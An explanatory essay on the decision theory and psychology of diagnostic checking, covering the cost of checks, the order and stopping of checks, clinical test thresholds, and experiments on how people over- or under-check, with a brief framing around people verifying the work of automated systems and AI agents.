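# How people decide how many diagnostic checks to make, and what this means for human oversight of automated systems

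## What a diagnostic check is and what it costs

Diagnosis means finding out which fault, if any, explains what a person observes, such as a stopped machine or a patient's pain. A diagnostic check (or test) is an observation or intervention made to learn which fault is present. Mechanics, doctors, plant operators and software engineers all make such checks. Every check takes time, money or other resources, and nothing about the fault itself shows them when they have made enough. Engineers and psychologists have studied how people handle this problem since at least the 1960s. It matters more now that machines do much of the diagnosing and people check the machines.

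An electronics technician is repairing an oscilloscope, an instrument that draws an electrical signal as a trace on a screen. The technician feeds in a test signal, but the screen shows a single bright vertical line instead of a wave. The spot on the screen is moving up and down with the signal, but nothing is sweeping it from left to right. This suggests three hypotheses: the fault is in the circuit that generates the sweep, the amplifier that carries the sweep to the screen, or the supply line that powers both. Based on past repairs, the technician might put their probabilities at 50, 30 and 20 percent, though these figures are invented and few technicians would use numbers at all. Each figure is a prior probability, which is how likely someone judges a fault to be before making the next check.

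The supply line is the least likely fault, but measuring it takes half a minute, so the technician starts there. The voltage is normal. That leaves the generator at 62.5 percent and the amplifier at 37.5 percent, since their probabilities must now add up to 100 percent and keep their earlier ratio of five to three. Next the technician checks the generator's output, which should be a steadily rising voltage, and finds a flat line. If only one part has failed, it is almost certainly the generator. The technician could find out which component inside the generator failed, but there is a spare board on the shelf, so the technician swaps the board, sees the wave come back, and stops checking.

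The "if" in that story is a real assumption. Breese and Heckerman (1996) make the same assumption in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, a paper on how a computer should plan repairs, on the grounds that two parts of a device seldom fail at the same time.

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from the company's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, describes the same loop of guess, test and revised guess. It gives two ways to test a guess: comparing what the system is doing with what the guess predicts, or changing the system in a controlled way and watching what happens. Swapping the board was a test of the second kind as well as a repair. Sometimes only the second kind is available. Breese and Heckerman mention the driver file that lets a computer communicate with a printer, which a user can easily reinstall but can hardly inspect for damage.

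Checks also sometimes give wrong results. The detection rate is the share of real faults that a check, or the person making it, catches. A false alarm is a result that indicates a fault that isn't there. In the oscilloscope, for example, a short circuit in the amplifier could flatten the generator's output, and the technician would then replace a working generator.

The two kinds of error trade off against each other. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain why using the example of eye pressure, which tends to be higher in people with glaucoma than in people without it. The two groups overlap, so any cut-off will put some people on the wrong side. In their illustration for breast cancer, a radiologist who calls for follow-up at a 5 percent probability of cancer catches 80 of every 100 cancers and raises a false alarm for 20 of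 every 100 healthy women. With a cut-off of 2 percent, the same radiologist, reading the images equally well, catches 95 and raises a false alarm for 50.

How likely an alarm is to be correct depends heavily on the prior probability of a fault. Suppose one machine in a thousand is faulty, and a check catches 99 percent of the faulty machines but also flags 1 percent of the sound ones. Among 100,000 machines, it will flag 99 faulty ones and 999 sound ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) make the general point that when danger is rare, most warnings from an automatic system are false, even if its detector is very sensitive.

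A stopping rule determines when a person stops checking and acts. In Breese and Heckerman's account of ordinary diagnosis, checking ends when one cause is left or when the diagnosis is narrow enough to support action. How narrow it must be depends on its purpose, and Rasmussen (1991), in *Diagnostic reasoning in action*, separates diagnosis that aims to explain a fault from diagnosis that aims to compensate for it or repair it. The technician stopped at the board because boards are what the workshop replaces. A manufacturer who wanted to know why so many of these boards were failing would have had to keep checking. A person can also give up and call for help. An earlier article, also titled *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, includes a call to the service department, at a price, among the possible moves for a user whose report won't print.

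The technician could have stopped sooner, too. After the supply reading, replacing the generator board had a five-in-eight chance of fixing the fault. Whether to replace it then or spend another minute probing depends on what the board costs, how long the swap takes, and what the minute is worth.

### The kinds of cost

Time and money are the obvious costs of a check. Breese and Heckerman give every component a cost of observing it and a separate cost of repairing it, and for many workshop jobs those two costs cover most of what matters. The value of a check is then the expected loss it prevents minus its cost, which has to include more than time and money.

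A fault may go on doing harm while someone looks for it. If a server is corrupting customers' files, every minute of diagnosis corrupts more of them. Google's chapter tells new engineers facing a major outage to get the service working as well as it can, for instance by sending traffic elsewhere, before they look for the cause. Novice pilots likewise learn to fly the aeroplane first and then troubleshoot. Goodstein, Pedersen and colleagues (1974), in *The Operator's Diagnosis Task under Abnormal Operating Conditions in Industrial Process Plant*, describe the sequence for an operator facing an alarm. The operator notices a change, judges how bad things could get and how soon, finds a control that lowers the risk, adjusts it, and only then looks for the cause.

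This order works because the holding action often needs no diagnosis. If a temperature is climbing, cutting the energy input will limit the rise whether the fault is in the cooling or the load. Operators can therefore partly control how much harm a delay does, and a holding action that causes little disruption can give them time for several more checks. But a holding action can also destroy evidence. The abnormal readings are gone once the plant is shut down, so Goodstein and colleagues see a need to store them beforehand.

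Some checks can themselves do damage. Nuclear power stations keep equipment such as emergency diesel generators on standby for accidents, and staff test it regularly to find out whether it would start. In *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, Kim, Martorell and colleagues describe four risks of such a test. It can trigger a reactor shutdown, it wears the equipment, staff may leave a valve in the wrong position afterwards, and the equipment may be unavailable for a real emergency while the test runs. They add these risks together and call a test "risk-effective" only when it removes more risk, by finding failures, than it adds. Their sum leaves out the radiation that workers receive and the burden of the work, because it has no way to express them.

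Software has a milder version of the same problem. Google warns that an engineer who turns on detailed logging to investigate a slow system may slow it further, and then can't tell how much of the slowness comes from the original fault.

Checks also take mental effort. Someone has to interpret each reading, which means knowing what a normal reading would be, and has to remember what the earlier readings ruled out and where the search was heading. This thinking takes time and is tiring, and people can do less of it by making more checks. The technician with the oscilloscope could have studied the circuit diagram, reasoned from the shape of the trace, and gone straight to one decisive measurement. Or the technician could have worked along the signal path point by point, comparing each voltage with the value printed on the diagram until one was wrong, which takes more measurements but much less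 thought. According to Rasmussen's *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (1976), electronics technicians use both methods and lean towards careful reasoning where taking a reading is risky or unpleasant.

Which method is efficient depends on what the observer counts. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1972), in *Experiments on data presentation to process operators in diagnostic tasks*, note that a rapid run of simple good-or-bad judgements looks wasteful to someone counting decisions, but very sensible to someone counting time and memory load. This complicates judging people by how many checks they make. A person who made only two may have reasoned hard about where to look, known the machine well, or not bothered to check further.

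### Two kinds of experience

People usually attribute a short list of checks to experience, which can be of two kinds. Domain experience is skill and practice in the field where the diagnosis is made. System experience is time spent with a particular machine or aid, including what the user has learned from its record. An engineer with twenty years in power stations who has just started in an unfamiliar control room has a lot of domain experience but no system experience. A receptionist who has looked after the same office printer for five years has plenty of system experience but no domain experience.

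Writers on troubleshooting classify the knowledge it requires in similar but slightly different ways. Google's chapter separates general troubleshooting skill from knowledge of the particular system, and says that relying on the general method alone is usually slower and less effective. Jonassen and Hung, who propose a design for training troubleshooters, distinguish experiential, domain and device knowledge.

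Domain experience and system experience can both shorten checking, but in different ways. Domain experience helps a person form better hypotheses and learn more from each result, so one well-chosen measurement may replace several. With system experience, a person knows how a particular system has behaved, for example that a gauge sticks or that an alarm has been false every time since the spring, and adjusts their prior probabilities accordingly. This can be a good reason to skip a check, but it doesn't make anyone better at performing one. A software update may also make a year's experience with a program worthless, without affecting the user's knowledge of the field.

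In most workplaces, experience with the task and experience with the system grow together, so a study that compares senior with junior staff will usually measure both at once. They can differ widely when a new automated system arrives. A radiologist may have read images for decades but used the new software for only a week.

### Finding, monitoring and verifying

In the oscilloscope repair, the technician knew from the start that something was wrong. Breese and Heckerman's basic method also assumes a fault exists, so the probabilities of the various faults add up to one. The technician can also catch and correct some mistakes during the repair. If he stops checking too early and replaces the wrong board, the screen still shows a vertical line and he resumes the search.

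Monitoring for a possible fault starts without a symptom and has no natural end. At any given moment, there is most likely no fault. The person monitoring has to decide how often to check and how much to check, and a missed fault may show no sign for a long time. Regular tests of standby generators are an example.

In verification, a person decides whether to accept a diagnosis that another person or a machine has already made. For automated systems, this means checking an output against other evidence before accepting it. The relevant prior probability is how often this source is wrong in similar cases. In principle, verifying takes less work than finding the fault from scratch, because the verifier needs only the necessary checks, the smallest set that settles whether the diagnosis is right. If a colleague reports that the sweep generator has failed, two readings (its supply and its output)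 are nearly enough to confirm or reject that diagnosis. But a wrong diagnosis, once accepted, can look the same as a right one until its consequences appear, perhaps in another department or the following year.

So a habit that works well in one of these tasks may work badly in another. Someone repairing an oscilloscope can reasonably make a quick check, act on it and see whether the machine recovers, because a mistake will show up when it doesn't. A person who monitors or verifies often gets no such feedback.

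Automation has moved people from finding faults towards monitoring and verifying. Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, observed that automating routine tasks creates a need for supervision and checking. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote that the operator of an automated industrial plant is left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it doesn't work. On this account, operators still find faults, but only rarely, when something unusual has happened, and they may be out of practice. Bainbridge also found it odd that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. The operator can't follow each of the controller's decisions as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

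Meanwhile, researchers in artificial intelligence were automating diagnosis. The earlier *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* article describes the hope that an automated local expert would spare the user with the failed print job a call to the help desk. Such a system is a decision aid, which offers a diagnosis or a recommended action for a person to verify. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, take over more of the work. An agent asked to fix a software fault can choose the checks, make them, settle on a cause and write the repair. The person who asked for the repair may watch some of this, and at the end has to decide whether to accept the result.

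The evidence is mixed on whether experienced workers make fewer checks than beginners, although many people assume they do. Where they do check less, they may be working efficiently, or they may be missing faults that a few more checks would have caught. This raises the question of how to design a human checking step, since the people doing the checking will gain experience too.

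## Calculating whether another check is worth making

Judging whether an experienced person checks efficiently or carelessly requires some idea of how many checks the job needed. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a short calculation for this. People seldom know its inputs exactly, but they can use it to see which inputs matter and how wrong an estimate must be to change the answer.

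### The value of one check

Suppose someone has finished a piece of work and will hand it over unless a check turns up a fault. The check catches a fault if the fault is present, which has probability p, and if the check detects it, which has probability d (the detection rate). Each catch avoids a loss L. The check can also raise a false alarm on sound work. This happens with probability (1 − p)·f, where f is the share of sound cases that the check flags, and it costs K, such as an hour spent looking for a fault that isn't there. The check itself costs c whatever it finds. Its average value is therefore

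V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·K − c

and it is worth making when V is above zero. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a paper they first presented in 1991, give the same rule for computer programs that advise on diagnosis: recommend a test only if the information is worth more than the test costs.

L is how much worse it is to let the fault through than to catch it now. If the repair takes ten minutes either way, L doesn't include those ten minutes.

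Suppose a missed fault in a job causes 200 minutes of extra work. A check takes 5 minutes, catches 80 percent of faults and never raises a false alarm. If 5 percent of such jobs contain a fault, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 minutes and takes 5, for a net gain of 3 minutes. The break-even probability of a fault is 5 / (0.8 × 200), or 3.1 percent, below which the check takes more time than it saves on average.

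False alarms can cancel out a gain this small. If the same check flagged one in ten sound jobs, and each false alarm wasted half an hour, the gain at 5 percent would shrink from 3 minutes to about 9 seconds.

Now suppose the check, again without false alarms, finds nothing. Out of 1,000 such jobs, 50 contain a fault and the check catches 40, which leaves 10 faulty jobs among the 960 that passed. The probability of a fault has dropped to about 1 percent. A second, independent check would save less than 2 minutes on average but take 5, so the person should stop, even though about one in a hundred of the jobs that pass will still go out with a fault.

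The second check is independent if it is as likely to catch a fault the first one missed as any other fault. Rereading a report with the same misunderstanding isn't independent, so it is worth even less than the formula suggests.

A larger loss justifies more checks, but not many more. With these figures, each clean result cuts the probability of a fault to roughly a fifth of its previous value, so the loss must be about five times larger for each additional check to be worth making. The first check is worth making once L exceeds 125 minutes, and the thresholds for the second and third are 600 and nearly 3,000 minutes.

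Underestimating p can waste more time than overestimating it. Checking when the true probability is 2 percent wastes 1.8 minutes on average, while skipping the check when it is 10 percent wastes 11. If a check produces no false alarms, making it unnecessarily wastes at most the time it takes, but the loss from skipping it grows with p and L. When the estimates are vague and the check is quick, this is a reason to make it.

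### Who bears the loss

The person making a check often doesn't bear the whole loss that it prevents. Suppose an employee spends all 5 minutes on the check, but another department would do three quarters of the 200 minutes of extra work caused by a missed fault. For the employee, L is 50, and the break-even probability is 5 / (0.8 × 50), or 12.5 percent. At a fault probability of 5 percent, the organisation gains 3 minutes on average from the check, while the employee loses 3. At probabilities between 3.1 and 12.5 percent, an employee who correctly weighs their own time may therefore skip a check that would save the organisation time.

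The organisation could close that gap by making the employee bear more of the loss, or by compensating them for three quarters of the time they spend checking, for example by cutting their other work by 3.75 minutes for every check. Either change would bring the employee's break-even point back to 3.1 percent, which better training in estimating probabilities would not do. Compensating for the time may be easier, since checks happen every day and losses are rare and hard to trace to one person.

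Someone has reason to check too much if they take all the blame for a missed fault while other people pay for the checks. A doctor who orders a scan, for example, uses the patient's time and somebody else's money.

### Which check to make first

In the oscilloscope repair, the technician knew there was a fault and had to choose which of several places to check first. Suppose one of three parts is faulty. A has a 50 percent chance of being the faulty part and takes 10 minutes to check, B has a 30 percent chance and takes 2 minutes, and C has a 20 percent chance and takes 1 minute.

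A technician who starts with the most likely cause checks A, then B, then C. The technician always spends 10 minutes on A, goes on to B half the time and reaches C a fifth of the time, for an average of 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 11.2 minutes. The reverse order, C-B-A, averages 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.6 minutes. It is faster because the two quick checks find the fault half the time, and the technician can then skip the 10-minute check.

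The best order ranks the suspects by probability divided by checking time, highest first. Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013) prove this in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* by swapping adjacent checks. Suppose the technician, who used to check A just before B, now checks B first. When A is the faulty part, the technician makes an extra 2-minute check on B, which adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 minute on average. When B is the faulty part, the technician avoids the 10-minute check on A, which saves 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average. The swap affects no other check, so it saves 2 minutes on average overall. A swap like this saves time whenever a suspect comes just before one with a higher ratio, so the best order runs from the highest ratio to the lowest.

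Psychologists were considering similar ideas by 1955, when Stolurow, Bergum and colleagues published *The Efficient Course of Action in "Trouble Shooting"*, whose full title mentions both probability and cost. Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse later used the ratio to plan repairs by computer, in the earlier of the two articles called *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*.

Kalagnanam and Henrion tried the rule on motorcycle engines. They asked two experienced mechanics in what order they would check the possible causes of five common symptoms, how likely each cause was and how long it took to check. For an engine that idled badly, one mechanic would check the idle-speed setting first and an air leak third, although he thought the leak was twice as likely and would take no longer to check. His order would take 50 minutes on average, compared with 32 for the ratio order. Across all the symptoms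 and both mechanics, the ratio order cut the expected time by 14 percent, and it remained faster unless the estimates were wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Kalagnanam and Henrion calculated these times from the mechanics' estimates and did not time any repairs.

One mechanic accepted that the new order was better, but the other preferred his own because it followed the chain of causes through the engine. Kalagnanam and Henrion also suggest that the mechanics may not have been trying to save time. A mechanic who charges for time might do best with the slowest diagnosis that the customer will still think reasonable, so an order of checks that looks like poor judgement may benefit whoever is paid to make them.

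The ratio rule depends on several assumptions:

- **There is exactly one fault.** If there may be several, finding one doesn't end the search, and the technician has to test the whole device again after each repair. Kubát and Ullrich, in *Some Variants of Fault-Finding Procedures*, work out the case of three components that cost the same to check. If testing the whole device is cheap enough, the best plan is to check the likeliest component first and the least likely one next, because the technician can then often infer the state of the middle one. Ottosen and Jensen (2010), in *When To Test?*, study a further choice, that of postponing the test of the whole device instead of running it after every repair.
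- **Each check costs the same whenever it comes.** If two components sit behind one panel, most of the cost is in removing the panel, and checking the second component is then nearly free. The technician should weigh the two together.
- **Checks are perfect.** Nachlas, Loney and Binney (1990) find the ratio order optimal for perfect tests and need a separate model for imperfect ones. If the check on C catches only 80 percent of faults, a clean result lowers C's probability from 20 percent to about 5, and C stays on the list. As long as there are no false alarms and repeated checks are independent, the technician can rank suspects by the chance that the next check will find the fault, p·d, divided by its cost.
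- **The technician checks the last suspect too.** This matters more than it seems. If X has a 90 percent chance and takes 3 minutes, and Y has a 10 percent chance and takes 1 minute, the ratio puts X first. But a technician who trusts the single-fault assumption can just check Y, since either result settles the matter in 1 minute.

### Splitting the search in half

The ratio rule treats each check as a test of one component, but one measurement can test several components when they form a chain. For example, a signal may pass through eight amplifier stages in turn, and one of them is faulty. If the signal is good after stage four, the fault is in the last four stages; otherwise it is in the first four. The technician then measures at the middle of the half that contains the fault, and by continuing this way always finds the faulty stage in three measurements. In a chain of 64 stages, this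 method takes 6 measurements, while working along from one end takes about 32 on average.

This is half-splitting. In *Studies of Complex Behavior and Their Relation to Trouble Shooting*, a review for the US Army, Czeh (1957) credits the technique to Miller, Folley and Smith and says that nobody seemed to have compared it experimentally with any other. The arithmetic is sound, but it includes only the number of measurements, not the thought each one takes.

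The best place to measure is the point where the fault is equally likely to be on either side. If the last of eight stages causes half of all failures, the first measurement belongs just before that stage. Ease of access also matters, since a technician may do better with a slightly uneven split at an easy test point than with an even one behind a sealed cover.

Half-splitting also loses its advantage when faults are common. A bad signal at the midpoint then shows that at least one earlier stage has failed, but not whether the later stages work. Kubát and Ullrich found that in a chain of four equally reliable components, each with at least a 38 percent chance of being faulty, the cheapest method is to check one stage at a time from the front, repairing along the way. They also show that taking the most informative measurement each time doesn't always give the lowest total cost.

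### When to stop taking readings

A person taking unreliable readings can always take another, so they need a rule for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one in the 1940s, called the sequential probability ratio test. The observer chooses what rate of each kind of error to tolerate, keeps a running total of how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other, and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower limit.

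Suppose a part is either sound or faulty and each reading is right three times out of four. A "faulty" reading is then three times as likely from a faulty part as from a sound one, so it triples the odds of a fault, while a "sound" reading divides them by three. An observer who will accept a 5 percent error rate in each direction needs evidence of about 19 to 1. A lead of two readings for either side gives only 9 to 1, but a lead of three gives 27 to 1, so the observer stops there. This takes 5.6 readings on average and gives the right answer 96 percent of the time. An observer who fixed the number of readings in advance and went with the majority would need 11 to be as accurate.

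In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) considered evidence that arrives in a continuous, noisy stream, and calculated how much less observation time the sequential test needs on average than a test of fixed length. When both kinds of error have the same limit, the reduction is always between 36 and 75 percent. It is 51 percent for a test that is right 95 percent of the time, and 58 percent for one that is right 99 percent of the time.

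Many diagnoses call for unequal limits, because missing a fault is worse than a false alarm. Doerks and colleagues show that the guaranteed saving disappears when the limits are unequal. The sequential test may need almost as many observations as the fixed one under whichever hypothesis takes longer to settle. The savings are also averages, so an unlucky run of conflicting readings can extend the test well past the fixed number of observations.

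The rule can include prior probability as a head start. Someone who thinks a part is equally likely to be sound or faulty needs a lead of three clean readings to reach odds of 27 to 1 that it is sound. Someone who knows that nine in ten such parts are sound starts at 9 to 1 and needs a lead of only one. The second person therefore takes a third as many readings, or fewer, even though both require the same confidence before stopping and read the instrument equally well.

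### When to act without checking

The formula for V assumed that, without a check, the person would carry on as if nothing were wrong. But someone who skips the check may instead act as if the fault were there. After the supply reading, the oscilloscope technician put the probability of a generator fault at 62.5 percent and of an amplifier fault at 37.5 percent. Suppose swapping either board takes 10 minutes and probing the generator's output takes 1. Swapping the generator board at once takes 10 minutes, plus another 10 if the amplifier is at fault, for an average of 13.75. Probing first takes 11. If a generator fault had been 95 percent likely, swapping at once would have averaged 10.5 minutes, so probing first would have been slower.

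A check may therefore not be worth making if the fault is either too unlikely or too likely. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) turned this into a rule for doctors, based on two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

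Both thresholds follow from the quantities in V, with L as the benefit of treating a sick patient and K as the harm of treating a healthy one. With no test available, treatment is the better bet when p is above K / (K + L). If L is 200 and K is 50, that is 20 percent. Now add a test that catches 80 percent of cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy people:

- If the test is free, it is useful between 3 and 53 percent. Outside that range no result can move the probability across the 20 percent line, so the doctor would do the same thing whatever the test showed.
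- If the test costs 5, in the same units as L and K, the range narrows to between 6 and 47 percent.
- If it costs 20, the range is 15 to 29 percent.
- At a cost of 28 the two thresholds meet at 20 percent, and nobody should have the test.

Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, made this calculation for feverish patients in rural Burkina Faso. They estimated that untreated malaria kills 3.7 percent of the children under five who have it but only 0.14 percent of older patients, and assumed that treatment kills one patient in 10,000. Counting deaths alone, they got these results:

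| Patients | Chance that malaria is causing the fever | Range in which testing pays | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five, dry season | 3.2% | 0.08% to 3.1% | Treat without testing |
| Under five, rainy season | 63.1% | 0.2% to 3.2% | Treat without testing |
| Five and over, dry season | 1.7% | 1.8% to 89.9% | Neither test nor treat |
| Five and over, rainy season | 25.1% | 3% to 60.9% | Test |

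The World Health Organization advised testing every such patient. According to this calculation, testing is worthwhile in only one of the four groups, although two of the others are almost exactly on a threshold and a small change in the estimates would move them across it.

Counting money as a cost changed the best choice again for the older patients in the rainy season. The test cost €0.71 and the standard drug €2, and Bisoffi and colleagues valued a death averted at no more than €3,150. The best choice was then neither to test nor to treat, because the test was worth using only if it cost less than €0.64, and the drug was worth giving only if malaria was at least 52.5 percent likely. With an older drug that cost €0.14, the best choice was to treat everyone without testing. So the same patient should be tested, sent home or treated depending on what the person calculating counts as a cost.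 The calculation also leaves out any benefit from a negative result that leads the nurse to look for another cause of the fever.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports that calculations favour treating tuberculosis from a probability of 2 or 3 percent, while most doctors say they would wait for 20 to 50 percent. This may be partly because they would regret harming a healthy patient more than failing to treat a sick one.

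### Why looking one check ahead can mislead

These calculations all get harder when several checks are available, because the value of one depends on the others. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) illustrates this with a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each is worth less once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense, are complements, because neither is much help in predicting rain on its own, but rain is likely when the two are close.

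The repeated check in the 200-minute example was a substitute, so valuing the checks one at a time gave the right answer. When checks are complements, a person who considers only whether the next check is worth making may never start, even if several checks together would be worth making.

*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives a small example that fits a repair well. Exactly one of two boards is faulty, with even odds. Replacing the right board gains 1, replacing the wrong one loses 3, and leaving the machine alone gains nothing. Two independent checks are available, and each points to the right board three times out of four. After one check, replacing the board it points to gains, on average, 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, which is no better than doing nothing. Each check alone is therefore worth nothing, so anyone who had to pay for it would refuse.

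A technician who makes both checks can replace a board only when the results agree. They agree on the right board 9 times in 16 and on the wrong one 1 time in 16, so the average gain is 9/16 − 3/16 = 6/16, or 0.375. If each check costs 0.1, the pair costs 0.2 and is clearly worth making. The first check is worth making because, after it, a second result can change the decision.

*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012), by the same pair, gives an even starker case, in which each of two observations is uninformative on its own but together they settle the question. This can happen in everyday software. Suppose a program fails whenever two of its parts come from different releases, and each part is equally likely to come from either of two releases. Reading one version number does not change the chance of a mismatch, but reading both shows whether there is one.

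The full remedy is to work out the value of every possible sequence of checks, but the number of sequences grows so fast that even a computer can't do this for more than a few checks. Heckerman and colleagues propose a shortcut for when no single check is worth its cost. It ranks the checks by their individual net value, then calculates what the top two are worth together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its combined cost, the decision-maker makes the first check in it and repeats the calculation with the result.

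It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry, in which a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease lost little accuracy by looking only one test ahead. They also cite a 1990 proof by Kalagnanam and Henrion that looking one check ahead is enough when each fault fully determines what the checks will show and the person is minimising average cost. Many workshop faults come close to this case. The risk of looking only one check ahead is greatest when single checks are weak and a wrong action does much more harm than a right one does good, because then no single result is convincing enough to act on.

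## Predicting how people depart from the calculation

Psychologists have tested how closely people follow such calculations by selling them information in the laboratory. The experimenter sets the odds, the prize and the price, so can work out exactly how many checks a person should make. In other experiments, people look for simulated faults, and a check takes thought as well as time.

### Paying to look

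*Optimal strategies for seeking information* (Edwards, 1965) brought Wald's stopping problem into psychology, in a version where the observer pays for each reading. Edwards had already tried a simpler game on ten students and described it at a 1962 symposium, whose proceedings Hunt and Zink (1964) edited as *Predecisional Processes in Decision Making*. One of 16 holes in a board won a prize. The player had one guess, but could first pay to look into holes one at a time. Each student played 48 rounds at each of eleven sets of prices, for real money.

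When the prize is 12 cents and each look costs 2 cents, the best plan is to guess without looking, and well over half the time the students did so. In another game, the prize was 40 cents and later looks cost more than early ones. The best plan there is to keep looking until the winning hole turns up, which the students did nearly half the time. They clearly responded to the prices, but many bought looks in the first game or stopped too soon in the second. These were the only mistakes possible in each game, so some of them may have been plain inconsistency.

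The students did much worse when the prize was 20 cents and each look cost 2 cents. Guessing at once wins one time in 16, so it earns 1.25 cents on average. Looking until the hole is found takes 8.4 looks on average, which cost 16.9 cents and leave a profit of 3.1 cents. Most plans in between do worse than both. For example, stopping after five looks and guessing loses an average of 1.25 cents a round. A player who considers only the next look will never start, because it costs 2 cents and raises the expected winnings by only 1.25 cents. The students earned 2.67 cents a round less than the best plan would have, only slightly better than the 3.1-cent shortfall from choosing a stopping point at random.

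Across all eleven games, participants lost an average of 1.53 cents a round relative to the best plan, compared with 2.82 cents for random choice. Edwards concluded that they were doing the best they could and that this was "pretty good".

He also ran the game in reverse, with a fine for finding the special hole and a small payment for each safe look, so that a cautious player would look less. Of the ten students, five were cautious in both versions and five in neither. In games where a player could err in either direction, the cautious players lost 2.19 cents a round and the others 1.01. Where caution was the best policy, the cautious players lost 0.91 cents and the others 1.76. Ten students are too few to show how common each type is, but their consistency suggests that two people with the same instructions and prices may check different amounts, and that the prices determine who does better.

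In *Information versus Reward in Binary Choices*, Tversky and Edwards (1966) had people get information by giving up a chance of payment rather than by paying for it. On each trial, a participant could either watch which of two lights came on or bet on one without seeing the result. If one light comes on more often, the best plan is to watch until it is fairly clear which one, then bet on it every time. Participants watched much more than this plan requires. Going back to watch would make sense if the odds might change, and people may find it hard to believe they won't. Practice can reduce such errors. In Rodenburg's repeated two-way choice, people could buy information or observe it free, and their behaviour moved towards the optimum over time.

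People will also pay for information that can't change what they do, even though it has no value by the calculation in the previous section. *Paying For Confidence* examines this behaviour and discusses an earlier experiment in which students would go on holiday whether they passed or failed an exam, but still wanted the result before deciding. They may have been confused, since the holiday would be a reward if they passed and a consolation if they failed, and it is easy to mistake having different reasons for going with having a different choice to make.

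Stakes that no longer apply can also distort people's choice of what to check. In *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, Meder and Nelson (2012) had people learn to sort items into two categories using features that were only partly reliable. People then chose one feature to look at before classifying each new item. In one experiment, the two categories earned different rewards during learning. People looked at the feature that earned them most when those rewards stayed the same. But when the rewards changed so that only accuracy counted, they tended to look at the feature that would have been most useful under the old rewards, even though it was no longer best for accuracy or reward.

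### Tracing rusty water

In the punchboard game, looking into an empty hole rules out only that hole. Edwards pointed out that pieces of information in real life are related, so one helps to interpret another. Someone looking for a fault in a machine can use these relationships to avoid some checks, if they are willing to think them through.

*Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis* (Shreeves, Gugerty and Moore, 2020) describes three experiments on this, with 76, 98 and 105 university students. The students saw a diagram of water tanks joined by pipes. Clean water entered on one side, but one tank was rusty, so rusty water came out of at least one outlet on the other. Clicking on a pipe showed whether its water was clean or rusty, took 2.5 seconds and cost 10 imaginary dollars. Checking a tank directly cost 80 and took longer. The researchers told the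 students that only one tank was rusty and that they should keep the cost down. After each problem, the students saw what they had spent and what a good total would have been.

Suppose four tanks feed the rusty outlet, and three of them also feed an outlet that is running clean. Rust from any of those three would have reached the clean outlet too, so the fault must be in the fourth tank. Finding the fault this way, without testing a pipe, is called elimination. People do the same at home when a laptop can't get a Wi-Fi signal but a phone can, and they conclude that the problem is in the laptop.

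A student who backtracks reasons only from the rusty water. With general backtracking, the student treats all four tanks as suspects, tests a pipe among them, and narrows the list after each result. With stepwise backtracking, the student starts at the rusty outlet, tests the pipes leading into the last tank, and follows the rust upstream one tank at a time. Both methods find the fault, but the student runs some tests whose results could have been worked out from the clean outlets.

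Inference to the best explanation reduces the number of further tests needed when two outlets are rusty. Only one tank is at fault, so it must be one that feeds both outlets.

For problems with one rusty outlet, Shreeves and colleagues sorted the students by the method they used and got these results, where the ranges cover the three experiments:

| Method | Share of students | Pipe tests per problem | Seconds before each test | Seconds per problem |
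|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 18% | 1.6–1.8 | 27–41 | 69–90 |
| Moving from backtracking to elimination | 15–27% | 2.6–2.8 | 17–22 | 63–84 |
| General backtracking | 38–47% | 5.5–6.1 | 5–7 | 70–86 |
| Stepwise backtracking | 14–22% | 4.9–5.9 | 3–4 | 42–63 |

On the problems with two rusty outlets, 8 to 14 percent of students consistently used both elimination and inference to the best explanation. They needed 1.3 to 1.9 tests and thought for 28 to 44 seconds before each test.

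Most students made about three times as many tests as they needed. About 97 percent of their actions were on parts of the network that led to rusty water, so they weren't testing at random. They followed the symptom competently but neglected what they could have inferred from the normal readings. Czeh had recommended in 1957 that instructors stress the value of results that rule components out, even if they don't locate the trouble.

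### Why people make tests they don't need

A redundant test gives no information to someone who has already drawn every conclusion from the existing readings, but few people have done that. To rule out tanks in a network with about thirty suspects, the student has to trace the flow from each one, notice which reach a clean outlet, and remember which tanks that clears. A test takes a single click and replaces part of that work with a result that stays on the screen.

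Suppose that tracing takes 30 seconds and goes wrong one time in ten, and that each error adds a minute. The inference then takes 36 seconds on average. If each test takes 6 seconds, the person can run five and still finish sooner.

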